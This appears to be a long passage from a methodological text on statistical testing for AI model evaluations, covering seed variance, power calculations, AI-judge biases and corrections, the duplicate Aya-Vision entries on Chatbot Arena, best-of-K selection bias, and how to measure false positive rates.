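The seed can determine whether a method appears to work. Xu and colleagues trained a model on those of its own answers that matched the majority of its attempts. On AIME problems, accuracy changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points with three seeds. Training the same model on a stronger model's answers raised accuracy by 13.0 to 15.8 points with all three seeds, so any one of them would have led to the right conclusion. With a third method, which used majority agreement as a reward, the model collapsed into endless repetition with all three seeds, but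 after one, two or three rounds of training, so the method seems to cause the collapse and the seed seems to affect when it happens.

Safety scores also vary with the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same data and measured how often it went along with harmful requests. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness in every case tested, so that general finding is reliable. But one run on each of two data sets wouldn't be enough to show that one was 0.05 more harmful than the other.

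### Treating the training run as the unit

The remedy is to reduce each training run to one number, its average score, and compare the two sets of numbers. Ten thousand questions answered by one trained model still count as one observation of the method. With $n$ runs per method, average scores $\bar x_A$ and $\bar x_B$, and standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$ between runs, Welch's test uses

$$t = \frac{\bar x_A - \bar x_B}{\sqrt{(s_A^2 + s_B^2)/n}}$$

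The last column of Reimers and Gurevych's results uses this test. An alternative, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, did equally well and doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed. However, it needs at least six runs per method before its p-value can fall below 0.05.

*SD-Search* (2026) trained AI search agents five times with each of two methods. The average scores were 42.8% and 40.4%, both with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The paper declines to call the gap significant because five seeds are a modest sample. That seems too cautious for the overall average, since Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.0015 here. The test accounts for the small number of runs, though not for badly skewed scores.

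The number of runs should come from a power calculation before training starts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of $\Delta$ at the 5% level, each method needs roughly

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs, and one or two more when $n$ is small. The table includes that correction.

| Standard deviation between runs | To detect 5 points | To detect 3 points | To detect 2 points |
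|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3 runs | 4 runs | 6 runs |
| 3 points | 7 runs | 17 runs | 37 runs |
| 5 points | 17 runs | 45 runs | 100 runs |

These numbers depend heavily on $s$, which usually comes from a small pilot. In one example from Colas and colleagues (2018), a plausible underestimate of $s$ from five pilot runs would lead a researcher to choose 7 runs when 17 were necessary. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which for a large language model may cost more than the experiment. Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted 90% power, and the best estimate of $s$ gave 11 runs per recipe for their largest effect and 40 for a smaller one. Across their 95% interval for $s$, the 11 ranges from 3 to about 400.

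Runs with different seeds usually answer the same benchmark questions, so a test across seeds leaves out question noise, just as error bars based on reruns do. The runs usually share one set of training data too. Reimers and Gurevych's ideal comparison would draw new training, development and test data for every run, but few researchers have enough labelled data for that. In practice, a test across seeds supports only the claim that one method is better with this training data, on these questions.

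### When nobody can afford to retrain

If there is only one training run per method, the claim has to be limited to the resulting weights. A paired test is the right way to check whether one released model scores higher than another, and this doesn't require multiple training seeds. That comparison matters to someone choosing which model to use, because they will get those exact weights. But a single run per method can't support the explanation that often follows, that the model is better because of its new data or algorithm.

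Some one-seed results about a method are defensible. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, Verma (2026) accepts one seed for quantities that barely depend on the seed, such as a system's speed over repeated batches, but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy. Verma had earlier claimed from a single seed that a compressed four-bit number format was as good as the usual one, and retracted the claim when it didn't hold up under more seeds.

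Researchers with a small budget can spend it on repeating the baseline, which gives at least a rough $\sigma$ for every comparison in the study. In the 500-question example, where a paired test normally needs a gap of 3.6 points, a $\sigma$ of 1 point raises the required gap to 4.5 points and a $\sigma$ of 3 raises it to 9.1. These figures assume that the new method's scores vary as much as the baseline's. Borrowing $\sigma$ from a smaller model is riskier, as the difference between the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter code models suggests.

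Pooling related experiments can also help. Kirouane and Petrocheilos didn't have the resources for 11 runs of any one recipe, but they had trained 15 models, some with a second phase of training and some without. The two groups differed by 6.9 points (p = 0.0008), the only effect on accuracy in their project that held up statistically. A 6.9-point loss measured in a single run had no such support, and they reported it without interpreting it.

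## Scores from AI judges and human votes

Essays, chat replies and refusals of dangerous requests have no answer key, so benchmarks built from them rely on human votes or on an AI judge, a language model that rates each answer or picks the better of two. If the same judge scores both sides of a same-model comparison, its inconsistency contributes to the gap between them, but its consistent biases affect both sides equally and cancel out. The error bars can therefore pass this test even if another judge would have ranked two distinct models differently.

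### What cancels and what doesn't

Write $q_m$ for the true quality of model $m$'s answers, $h$ for the judge's general generosity, and $t_m$ for the extra credit it gives to that model's style, such as a habit of writing long answers. The model's expected score is $q_m + h + t_m$, and the expected gap between models A and B is

$$(q_A + h + t_A) - (q_B + h + t_B) = (q_A - q_B) + (t_A - t_B)$$

When the same judge scores both models, a tendency to score generously doesn't affect the difference between their scores. A preference for a certain style does affect it unless the models share that style, as they always do when a model is compared with itself.

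A judge's random inconsistency still affects the comparison of a model with itself, because the judge reaches a separate verdict on each answer. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge of converted database code that changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature 0. At that rate, on 500 items, the formula $\sqrt{d/N}$ gives a standard deviation of 1.8 points for the gap between two markings of the same saved answers. Two full runs of the model in the 500-question example differ by about as much. This noise does little harm to the error bars, because it creates more discordant questions, which the paired test takes into account.

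*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) checked an AI judge by comparing a model with itself. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 220 prompts twice at a temperature of 0.7, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated each answer separately on a 7-point scale. The second set of answers scored 0.05 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08. Most of the noise came from the model, and Kaplan attributes only 8% of the variance to the judge's inconsistency. That figure seems to count the noise in one rating, but the gap between two answers includes the noise in two ratings. About 15% is closer, so more prompts would still help more than a better judge.

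Claude Opus 5 rated a sample of the same answers 0.36 points lower than Sonnet did. If Sonnet had marked one arm and Opus the other, the expected gap between the arms would have been nearly six standard errors, large enough for the rule to detect a difference almost every time. The 0.36-point difference cancels out when the same judge marks both arms.

One comparison is too few to measure a false positive rate, but a later paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), reports 120. Forty versions of two small models each answered three sets of questions twice, and an AI classifier labelled the answers. The 95% interval for the difference between the two samples excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions on questions about self-interest, 1 on acceptance of human oversight, and 0 on harmful requests. That is 3 out of 120 where about 6 were expected,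 and luck can easily explain the shortfall.

### A second null test and its odd result

Kaplan's first study also included a subtler comparison in which the model stayed the same but the software that generated its answers changed. Speculative decoding speeds up a model by letting a cheaper one draft several tokens, which the full model then checks. Let $p(x)$ be the full model's probability for token $x$ and $q(x)$ the cheaper model's. The software accepts a drafted token with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement in proportion to $\max(0, p(x)-q(x))$. The total probability of producing $x$ is then

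$$q(x)\min\!\left(1,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right) + \max\big(0,\;p(x)-q(x)\big) = p(x)$$

The first term covers drafts that the software accepts, and the second covers replacements. The output follows the full model's probabilities however bad the drafts are, apart from tiny rounding errors. A real difference in quality would therefore point to a fault in the software, and this check found two such faults during development.

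In the final study, Qwen's speculative answers scored 0.05 points higher than the average of the two ordinary samples, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.16. On Llama-3.1-8B, the speculative answers scored 0.14 points lower, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.01, which excludes zero. Kaplan calls the Llama result "a property of this implementation on this model" but does not explain its cause.

This result could be luck. Its p-value is about 0.03, and the study made four such null comparisons, two for each model. If nothing was wrong, the chance that at least one of the four would be significant at the 5% level was about 19%.

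Kaplan offers several further observations in support of a real effect, none of which settles the matter:

- The loss was largest on 40 hard problems, at 0.46 points (interval −0.81 to −0.11). But the four comparisons covered five subjects each, and among 20 null results the chance of at least one this extreme is roughly 20%.
- A looser form of speculative decoding, which accepts nearly every draft, lost a similar 0.44 points on those problems. However, both losses are measured against the same two ordinary samples, so unusually good ordinary answers would have made both look bad. The drafting model on its own lost only 0.01 points against the same samples, which counts against this explanation, but with a margin of about 0.45 either way.
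- Speculative answers to the hard problems averaged 1,185 tokens, compared with 874 for ordinary ones. Yet the looser version's answers were no longer than usual across all 220 prompts, even though its ratings on the hard problems fell just as much. Extra length therefore doesn't account for the lower ratings.
- Rounding errors might be responsible, since the full model checks drafted tokens in a batch. A control designed to isolate them gave −0.16, with an interval from −0.56 to +0.24, which is compatible with no effect and with the whole loss. There is also no obvious reason why rounding should favour worse tokens.

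A software fault remains possible, especially one that affects only long answers, but this evidence is not enough to attribute the result to the implementation. Rerunning the hard problems with new seeds would be an easy check. If the loss of 0.46 points is real, one rerun has about a three-in-four chance of detecting it again.

### When the judge prefers the first answer

Comparing a model with itself can reveal a judge's bias if the bias depends on which arm an answer comes from rather than on the answer itself. The clearest example is position bias. Many judges pick the better of two answers shown side by side, and some tend to prefer the first.

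Suppose a judge picks the first answer 55% of the time when the two are equally good, and the harness always puts the same arm first. Over 500 prompts, that arm wins an average of 55% of the judgements. The usual test expects 50%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/500}$, or 2.24 points, so it declares a difference when an arm wins more than 54.4% or less than 45.6%. The false positive rate is

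$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{55 - 54.38}{2.22}\right) \approx 61\%$$

where 2.22 points is the standard deviation of the actual win rate. (The chance of a significant result in the other direction is negligible.) As with a run-level disturbance, more prompts make the problem worse. The rate is 17% with 100 prompts and over 99% with 2,000.

Randomizing the order separately for each prompt solves this. Each arm then has a $0.5 \times 0.55 + 0.5 \times 0.45 = 0.5$ chance of winning, and the false positive rate returns to 5%. Another option is to show the judge every pair in both orders, average the two verdicts, and count the result as one observation. If a judge always picks the same answer in both orders, counting 500 pairs as 1,000 independent judgements raises the false positive rate to about 17%.

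An auditor should show answers to the judge in the same order as the report did. If the report always showed its new model second, an audit with random order would pass even if the judge favoured one position. The auditor should also copy anything else that the judge can link to an arm, such as a visible model name. Arawjo notes that AI judges tend to favour long or confident answers and their own writing. These biases cancel when a model is compared with itself, unless the auditor's labels present one arm as the judge's own.

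### Uncertainty from the choice of judge

If a report claims that one model gives better answers, and not only that one judge prefers them, its error bars need to account for the choice of judge and the judge's instructions.

In the 500-question example, the gap between two models has a standard error of 1.83 points from answer noise. Suppose the gap also varies between suitable judges with a standard deviation of 2 points, because some like one model's style and others don't. With a single judge, the gap's total standard deviation is $\sqrt{1.83^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.71$ points. Two models that judges in general consider equal would then appear significantly different on these questions 19% of the time, while either model compared with itself would still appear significantly different only 5% of the time. Averaging the marks of five judges would reduce the total standard deviation to about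 2.04 points.

Messing measured how much the choice of judge affects scores on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three AI judges marked 141 responses from four models, using several versions of the instructions. Most responses were clearly safe, and the judges disagreed mainly about borderline refusals. Differences in strictness between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and all the judge-related terms together accounted for 73%. In this application and another that rated political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. If the errors follow a bell curve, a nominal 95% interval based on the usual standard errors would miss its target 36% to 56% of the time.

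Those figures apply to the score of a model or data set, not to the gap between two models. The largest component, strictness, cancels when the same judges mark both models. The gap depends on how much each judge favours one model over the other, and Messing acknowledges that the analysis doesn't isolate this.

Messing also tested how coverage changes with sample size, using 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard built from human votes. Three AI judges marked each pair under five versions of the instructions. The target was the average over all 15 combinations of judge and instructions, but the usual interval used only one combination. Coverage was reasonable with 100 pairs but fell to 78% with 2,000, because the interval narrows around the average for that one combination as the sample grows, not around the average for all 15.

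A coverage of 78% implies that the combinations differ with a standard deviation of about 1.25 times the standard error at 2,000 pairs. The same calculation as for a run-level disturbance gives coverage of about 94% with 100 pairs and 53% with 8,000. An ordinary same-model comparison would not reveal this variation, because both arms would use the same judge and instructions.

Giving each arm a different judge would capture this variation, but it would also add differences in strictness, which don't affect most published comparisons. A better check is to have several judges score the same saved answers from the two models in the report and see how much the gap between the models changes. Kaplan did something similar with a sample of the Qwen answers. A third judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked the eight sets of answers in the same order as Sonnet, and its average rating for each set was within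 0.2 points of Sonnet's. Each average covers only about 28 answers, so some of those differences are probably noise.

### Checking judges against people

Arawjo tested cases where people would score two groups equally but an AI judge might not. These cases correspond to the equal-average null, while comparing a model with itself tests only the identical-model null.

The simulated judges had faults such as favouring one group, rewarding length or avoiding the ends of the scale. The simulations ran each of nine common statistical tests 200 times on each of 2,046 scenarios with no true difference. When the tests used the judge's scores directly, they wrongly found a difference in 15% to 17% of runs on average. With a correction based on human marks, the averages were between 4.4% and 5.3%. Even with the correction, the rate reached 10% to 12.5% in the worst scenarios, but with only 200 runs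 per scenario, chance alone would produce a maximum of about 11% across so many scenarios.

On real data, the uncorrected tests found false differences far more often, in 57% to 97% of cases. Correction reduced this to 4% to 6%. Arawjo used four collections of items marked by people and several AI judges, and compared groups that contained the same items but were marked by different judges. The high rates show what can happen when a different judge marks each model. They don't apply to the more common case where one judge marks both.

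The correction is called prediction-powered inference. People mark a random sample of the items, and the judge marks everything. In its basic form, the corrected average is

$$\hat\theta = \bar h_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar j_{\text{rest}} - \bar j_{\text{sample}}\big)$$

where $\bar h$ is the average human mark, $\bar j$ the average judge mark, and $\lambda$ a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger for a judge that tracks the human marks closely. If the judge gives one model 5 points too many, it does so in the sample and in the rest, so the extra points cancel inside the brackets. The judge's marks then reduce the uncertainty without adding their bias. For this to work, the sample has to be random, and nobody may have used it to tune the judge. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-marked items for each model.

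This check is still needed when an AI judge agrees well with people. In the simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on standard scales, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because noise in a judge's scores makes its bias harder to detect, and with less noise, even a small bias becomes statistically significant.

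In a real example from Arawjo, six AI judges marked 860 student essays on four topics. Their average marks agreed well with human marks (weighted kappa = 0.66) but showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019), while trained human raters had found no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a 5-point scale and slightly underrated those on another. Correcting the AI marks with 30 human-marked essays per topic raised the p-value to 0.31.

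### Two identical entries on Chatbot Arena

In March 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B to Chatbot Arena, which scores models from human votes, without telling the organizers that they were the same (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). The team included researchers from Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. On the Arena's scale, a 17-point lead means voters should prefer the higher-scoring model about 52.4% of the time.

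LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the difference lay within the expected error because the confidence intervals overlapped. Overlap is a poor test, but a proper calculation supports the same conclusion. The paper gives margins of +19/−23 or the reverse for the higher score, and about 21 or 22 points for the lower. Treated as 95% intervals, these correspond to standard errors of about 10.7 and 11.0 points. For the gap,

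$$z = \frac{1069 - 1052}{\sqrt{10.7^2 + 11.0^2}} = \frac{17}{15.3} \approx 1.1$$

which gives a p-value of 0.27. Two identical entries would differ by at least this much in more than a quarter of such trials, and a significant gap would have needed about 30 points. LMArena quotes slightly different figures, 1069 ± 27 and 1054 with margins of 18 and 22, which give a p-value of about 0.38.

The calculation assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. They may be positively correlated, since both copies faced many of the same opponents, and that would make the 17-point gap more surprising. But the gap would be significant only if the correlation exceeded about 0.68.

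The result is not evidence that the Arena's error bars are too narrow, and a single comparison can't show that they are right either. Singh and colleagues were instead objecting to a policy that let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score. For that argument, it is enough that identical models get different scores by luck.

They also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059. That gap has a p-value of about 0.03, but the two versions may really differ in quality.

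### What picking the best entry does to a score

If a company enters $K$ identical copies and publishes the highest score, the published score is too high on average by

$$\text{bias} = \mathrm{SE} \times \operatorname{E}\big[\max(Z_1,\ldots,Z_K)\big]$$

where the $Z$s are independent standard normal variables. For two copies the expected maximum is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.56. With the standard error of about 10.8 points in the Aya experiment, the better copy should score about 6 points too high, and the average gap between the two should be about 12.

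The table extends this to more copies. The last column shows how often the best copy would differ significantly from one ordinary entry of the same model.

| Identical copies entered | Average bias of the best score | False positive rate against a single entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 5% |
| 2 | 6 points | 5% |
| 5 | 13 points | 9% |
| 10 | 17 points | 14% |
| 27 | 22 points | 24% |
| 50 | 24 points | 32% |

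Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, according to Singh and colleagues. An audit that compares one run with one run would miss the bias from picking the best version, even if the error bar on each score is correct. To detect it, the auditor has to copy the selection step by taking the best of $K$ runs for only one arm of the comparison. If the auditor takes the best of the same number of runs for both arms, the bias raises both scores equally and cancels out when the auditor subtracts them.

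The bias shrinks with more votes because the standard error shrinks. LMArena estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Messing independently projects about 10 points for 27 tests with 3,464 votes. Scaling LMArena's figure to that case gives about 9 points, so the two estimates agree well.

Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They report about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objects that the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, which the researchers chose. It adds that helping companies find their best model is useful.

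That objection is partly right, because real versions differ and the winner is often better as well as luckier. If true quality varies between versions with standard deviation $\tau$, and each score has standard error $\mathrm{SE}$, luck accounts for a fraction $\mathrm{SE}^2/(\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}^2)$ of the winner's expected lead over the average version. When $\tau$ equals the standard error, luck accounts for half the expected lead.

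LMArena's claim that the bias "quickly goes to zero" as fresh votes arrive is harder to accept. If the votes from private testing still count, the bias shrinks only in proportion to their share of the total. A bias of 11 points after 3,000 votes would fall to 5.5 points after 3,000 fresh votes and to 1 point after 30,000. LMArena planned to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Calculating the published score from the fresh votes alone would remove the bias immediately.

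Picking the highest score among identical copies of a model could gain more points with an AI judge than with human voters. For 27 tests with 3,464 votes per model, Messing projects a gain of 41 points with one judge and one set of instructions, compared with 10 for human voting and 7 for an average over three judges and five sets of instructions. The 41-point gain is possible only if the judge and instructions can change from test to test, which a developer can arrange when scoring its own models. On a leaderboard that uses the same judge and instructions for every entry, they would affect all 27 copies equally and so add nothing to the gain from picking the highest score.

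## Counting the false positives: how many comparisons are enough

The two identical Aya-Vision entries gave a single comparison. An auditor needs many, and the false positive rate measured from them is still an estimate with some error. If a rule gives 3 false positives in 40 comparisons, the measured rate is 7.5%, but a rule with a true rate of 5% would give 3 or more about a third of the time.

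### How precise a count can be

Suppose the rule's true false positive rate is $r$ and the promised rate is 5%. To have an 80% chance of showing that they differ, the auditor needs about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95} + 0.84\sqrt{r(1-r)}}{r - 0.05}\right)^2$$

independent comparisons, each with two fresh runs.

| True false positive rate | Comparisons needed | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
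| 20% | 26 | 52 |
| 15% | 53 | 106 |
| 10% | 185 | 370 |
| 7.5% | 670 | 1,350 |
| 6% | 3,900 | 7,900 |

The formula is too optimistic when the numbers are small. An exact test needs 33 comparisons, not 26, to detect a rate of 20%.

Large faults take few comparisons to find. In a split audit, counting ten answers to one question as independent gave a false positive rate of 44%, and nine comparisons have a better than 80% chance of exposing a fault that large. An audit of ordinary size can't distinguish a rate of 6% from 5%, but few readers would care about that difference. A sensible auditor decides beforehand how large a fault would matter and plans enough comparisons to detect it.

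If the rule never declares a difference in $n$ comparisons, its false positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (a one-sided 95% limit). It takes 59 comparisons without a false positive to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%.

A small audit gives only a rough estimate of how often a test raises false alarms. When Bounite and Iklassov compared real runs of the same AI agent under different hash seeds, 3 of 52 pairs differed significantly. That is 5.8%, with a Wilson interval from 2.0% to 15.6%, so the test might be too cautious or might raise false alarms three times as often as it should. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the 52 pairs as independent.

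### Pairs that share a run

An auditor with $K$ runs of a model can form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, but at most $K/2$ if each run is used only once. Bounite and Iklassov's 52 pairs came from 30 runs of seven agents, with three to six runs per agent. Without reusing a run, they could have formed only 14 pairs.

Sharing matters because one unusually high-scoring run can differ significantly from several others at once. If run scores follow a bell curve, the gaps in two pairs that share a run have a correlation of 0.5 in size, and the verdicts have a correlation of about 0.14. All the pairs together are then worth about

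$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{K(K-1)/2}{1 + 0.28\,(K-2)}$$

independent comparisons.

| Runs | All pairs | Pairs that share no run | Independent comparisons that all the pairs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | 3 | 7 |
| 12 | 66 | 6 | 17 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 25 | 85 |
| 110 | 5,995 | 55 | 190 |

By this calculation, the 52 pairs were equivalent to about 29 independent comparisons, and the interval for the 5.8% widens to roughly 1.5% to 20%. Bounite and Iklassov reach the same conclusion without this calculation, writing that their count "neither shows nor excludes miscalibration".

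The simplest approach is to use only pairs that share no run, since the ordinary formulas then apply. But this wastes runs, because about 110 runs compared in every possible pair give as much information as 370 runs used once each. Those 110 runs form 5,995 pairs, but the auditor can't calculate the error bar as if these were independent results, since many pairs share a run.

One way to get a realistic error bar on the false positive rate is to resample whole runs. Each resample draws $K$ runs at random from the $K$ available, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate over all pairs except those that match a run with its own copy. Those pairs always have a gap of zero, so including them would lower the rate. The spread of the rate over a few thousand resamples gives the interval. As with any bootstrap, the interval is unreliable with only a handful of runs.

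### What thousands of reshuffles can't add

Bounite and Iklassov also tested how well various rules detect a planted effect, by repeatedly splitting an agent's existing runs into two arms. They did this 2,000 times per setting and included a setting with no planted effect, where every finding is false. They warn against treating the results as a precise audit, because all the replicates for one agent are splits of the same twelve runs.

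In that pool, where the harness shuffled the tools separately for each case, a McNemar test on one run per arm found a false difference in 0.0% of replicates for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.0% for Mistral-Nemo-12B and 5.4% for Qwen3.5-9B. Each rate mostly reflects whether any of that agent's 66 pairs happened to differ significantly, and only 3 of the 198 pairs across the three agents did. Using 2,000 replicates therefore makes the rates look more firmly estimated than they are.

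With the benchmark's original tool order, which depends on the hash seed, the same test reported false differences in 22.3% of replicates for Llama and 17.3% for Mistral-Nemo. Llama had five such runs, which make ten pairs, and Mistral-Nemo had four, which make six. Two significant pairs for Llama and one for Mistral-Nemo would produce rates of about 20% and 17%, and would also account for all three significant pairs among the 52. If so, the 4,000 replicates added no information beyond the original three results.

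Recombining stored answers is worse, because it can hide a fault entirely. With ten stored answers to each of 500 questions, an auditor could build any number of artificial runs by picking one answer per question at random. But if a server problem had degraded the answers in one of the ten real runs, those bad answers would be spread evenly across the artificial runs, and a disturbance to a whole run would look like ordinary answer noise. In the 500-question example with a 1.5-point disturbance, the paired test gives a false positive 20% of the time on real runs but only about 5% of the time on recombined ones, so an audit that used recombined runs would almost certainly pass.

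### Checking the scores as well as the verdicts

The artificial runs do have a use, because they show how much the scores would vary if every question varied independently. Cochran's Q test compares that figure with the real spread between runs, and it needs no reshuffling. Write $C_j$ for the number of questions that run $j$ got right, $R_i$ for the number of runs that got question $i$ right, and $T$ for the total number of right answers. Then

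$$Q = (K-1)\,\frac{K\sum_j C_j^2 - T^2}{K\,T - \sum_i R_i^2}$$

With two runs, this is the approximate version of McNemar's test. With more, $Q/(K-1)$ is the variance of the run scores divided by the variance expected from independent questions. It should be close to 1, and it translates directly into a false positive rate for the paired test:

$$\text{false positive rate} \approx 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-1.96}{\sqrt{Q/(K-1)}}\right)$$

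Bounite and Iklassov calculated essentially this ratio. Averaged over the seven agents, scores under different hash seeds had 1.7 times the expected variance, and simulations with independent cases gave a ratio that high only 1.6% of the time. When the harness shuffled the tools separately for each case, the ratio was 0.9. A ratio of 1.7 implies a false positive rate of about 13%, so the 5.8% from counting verdicts was probably too low by chance. For Llama-3.1-8B alone, the standard deviation between runs was 2.09 points instead of the expected 1.33, which implies a false positive rate of about 21%. That agrees with the 22.3% above, but it isn't separate evidence because both figures come from the same five runs.

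The ratio is imprecise too. With twelve runs and no disturbance at all, it falls anywhere between 0.35 and 2.0 in 95% of cases.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* applied Cochran's Q to five runs of each of 14 models and found no sign of a disturbance under either of two prompts (p = 0.90 and p = 0.56). The five runs' average pass rates were within 0.8 points of each other under one prompt and 1.4 points under the other. But all five runs went to the provider as one batch job, so the run numbers have no known relation to when the runs took place, and the test could not have detected a difference between a busy day and a quiet one.

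### A false positive rate measured once

Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether training lets a model solve problems that were previously out of reach. A common rule relies on a single comparison: it counts a problem as newly reachable if the model failed all 128 attempts before training and succeeded at least once in 128 attempts afterwards. When they applied the rule to a model that had received no training between the two evaluations, 7 of 25 problems (28%) still counted as newly reachable.

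Each of the seven false positives came from a single lucky success, so requiring two successes looked like an easy fix. On the same comparison, the stricter rule flagged 0 of 25.

Their experiments happened to contain eleven separate evaluations of the untrained model. Any of the eleven can serve as "before" and any other as "after", which makes 110 ordered pairs. Order matters because the rule treats the two evaluations differently. Across all 110 pairs, the stricter rule flagged 5.8% of the problems that had seemed out of reach. One form of self-training had scored 4.8%, which would have looked like real progress against a false positive rate of zero. The original result of zero false positives was not unusual, because with a true rate of 5.8%, 25 independent problems would produce no false findings about 22% of the time.

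These are percentages of problems, so they don't give the chance that a whole evaluation contains a false finding. Two pairs can share an evaluation, so Xu and colleagues resampled the eleven evaluations rather than the 110 pairs, which gave an interval from 3.8% to 7.8%. Treating every problem in every pair as independent would have given an interval about half as wide. They add that a bootstrap over eleven evaluations may be unreliable.

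They also tried to find out how many evaluations are enough by recalculating the rate from every possible subset of the eleven. With four evaluations, the rate ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%. With nine, it stayed within 2 points of 5.8%, so they conclude that the rate settles at nine. This overstates how stable the rate is with nine evaluations, because any two subsets of nine share at least seven and are bound to agree closely. With all eleven, there is only one subset, so there is no spread. The rate would vary more across sets of nine fresh evaluations than it does across these subsets.

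Calculating the rate from theory wouldn't have helped much. A formula based on each problem's overall success rate gave 4.4%, partly because it assigned no chance of success to problems the model never solved in 1,408 attempts.

### When noisy cases drop out

Reusing leftover data can bias the estimate as well as make it imprecise. *SPRING-5* (Guan Zheng Huang, 2026) describes a benchmark for methods that rewrite the tool descriptions AI agents read. It has 20 tools, and a method scores well if agents then need fewer calls to finish their tasks, with a wrong answer counted as 25 calls. By convention, a new description "wins" if it lowers this count by at least 10% and does "harm" if it raises it by at least 5%. These thresholds have no guaranteed error rate, so the rate can only be found by comparing a description with itself.

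Huang measured the false positive rate in two ways. The direct way was to split all the evaluations of each tool's original description, which never changes, into separate groups and compare them. The other way, which took fewer resources, was to find tools in the experiments whose descriptions no method had edited and compare their scores with the baseline's.

| Model | Method | Identical descriptions that "won" | Identical descriptions that did "harm" | Tools that supplied data |
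|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Direct | 11.9% | 19.0% | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Cheaper | 11.7% | 15.4% | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct | 9.2% | 13.4% | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheaper | 0.0% | 4.2% | 11 of 20 |

The two methods roughly agree for Luna but not for Sol, where only 11 tools ever went unedited. Those 11 were also less noisy: the standard deviation between evaluations averaged 0.026 for them and 0.134 for the other nine. Rewriting methods tend to edit a description when something goes wrong, such as an error or a retry. This happens more often with erratic tools, so the estimate left out the noisier ones.

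The 0.0% is weak evidence by itself because it comes from only 24 comparisons. If the true rate was 9.2%, 24 independent comparisons would produce no wins about 10% of the time. The fivefold difference in standard deviation is stronger evidence of selection. The direct figures need care too, because Luna's 188,538 comparisons came from just 320 evaluation passes.

The bias had already misled Huang once. In an early analysis, Huang used the figures that took less work to produce and concluded that Sol was much less noisy than Luna, but the direct measurements of the two overlap across most of their range.

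An ordinary benchmark audit can have the same problem if the auditor discards runs with timeouts, or keeps only the models that someone happened to run twice, because either choice may remove the noisiest cases. Reporting how many cases dropped out, and why, lets a reader judge the risk.

### Looking at every p-value

The auditor can also check whether all the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should under a sound rule. Jeunen uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for this. Let $F_n(x)$ be the share of $n$ p-values at or below $x$. If they are evenly spread, $F_n(x)$ should be close to $x$ everywhere, and the test looks at the largest departure:

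$$D = \max_x \big|F_n(x) - x\big|$$

For independent comparisons, a value above about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ is significant at the 5% level. With 200 p-values, the cut-off is 0.096.

This test isn't the best way to find error bars that are slightly too narrow. If the bars are narrow enough to give a false positive rate of 10%, the true curve departs from the even spread by at most about 0.085, so 200 p-values would often miss the fault. The test is more useful for unexpected shapes. A plot of the p-values often shows what has gone wrong:

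- Too many small p-values, with a steady decline towards 1, suggest that the bars are too narrow.
- Too many large ones suggest that they are too wide, as when an unpaired test compares two runs on the same questions.
- A spike near 0.32 suggests that one enormous value dominates the data. If one attempt out of $n$ in an arm uses a huge number of tokens $X$, the gap between the arms' averages is about $X/n$, and so is its standard error. The test statistic is then close to 1 or −1 whatever the other attempts did, which gives a p-value of 0.32. This is how the faulty metric at Microsoft behaved.
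- A few tall spikes with nothing in between suggest a rare event or a small count. *Metric validation for AB testing* (2021) describes a Microsoft metric that gave only 8 different p-values in 200 simulated comparisons.

The last pattern is normal for exact tests on answers marked right or wrong. With ten discordant questions, the exact McNemar test can produce only six p-values: 0.002, 0.021, 0.109, 0.344, 0.754 and 1. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would reject that pattern even though the McNemar test is working correctly.

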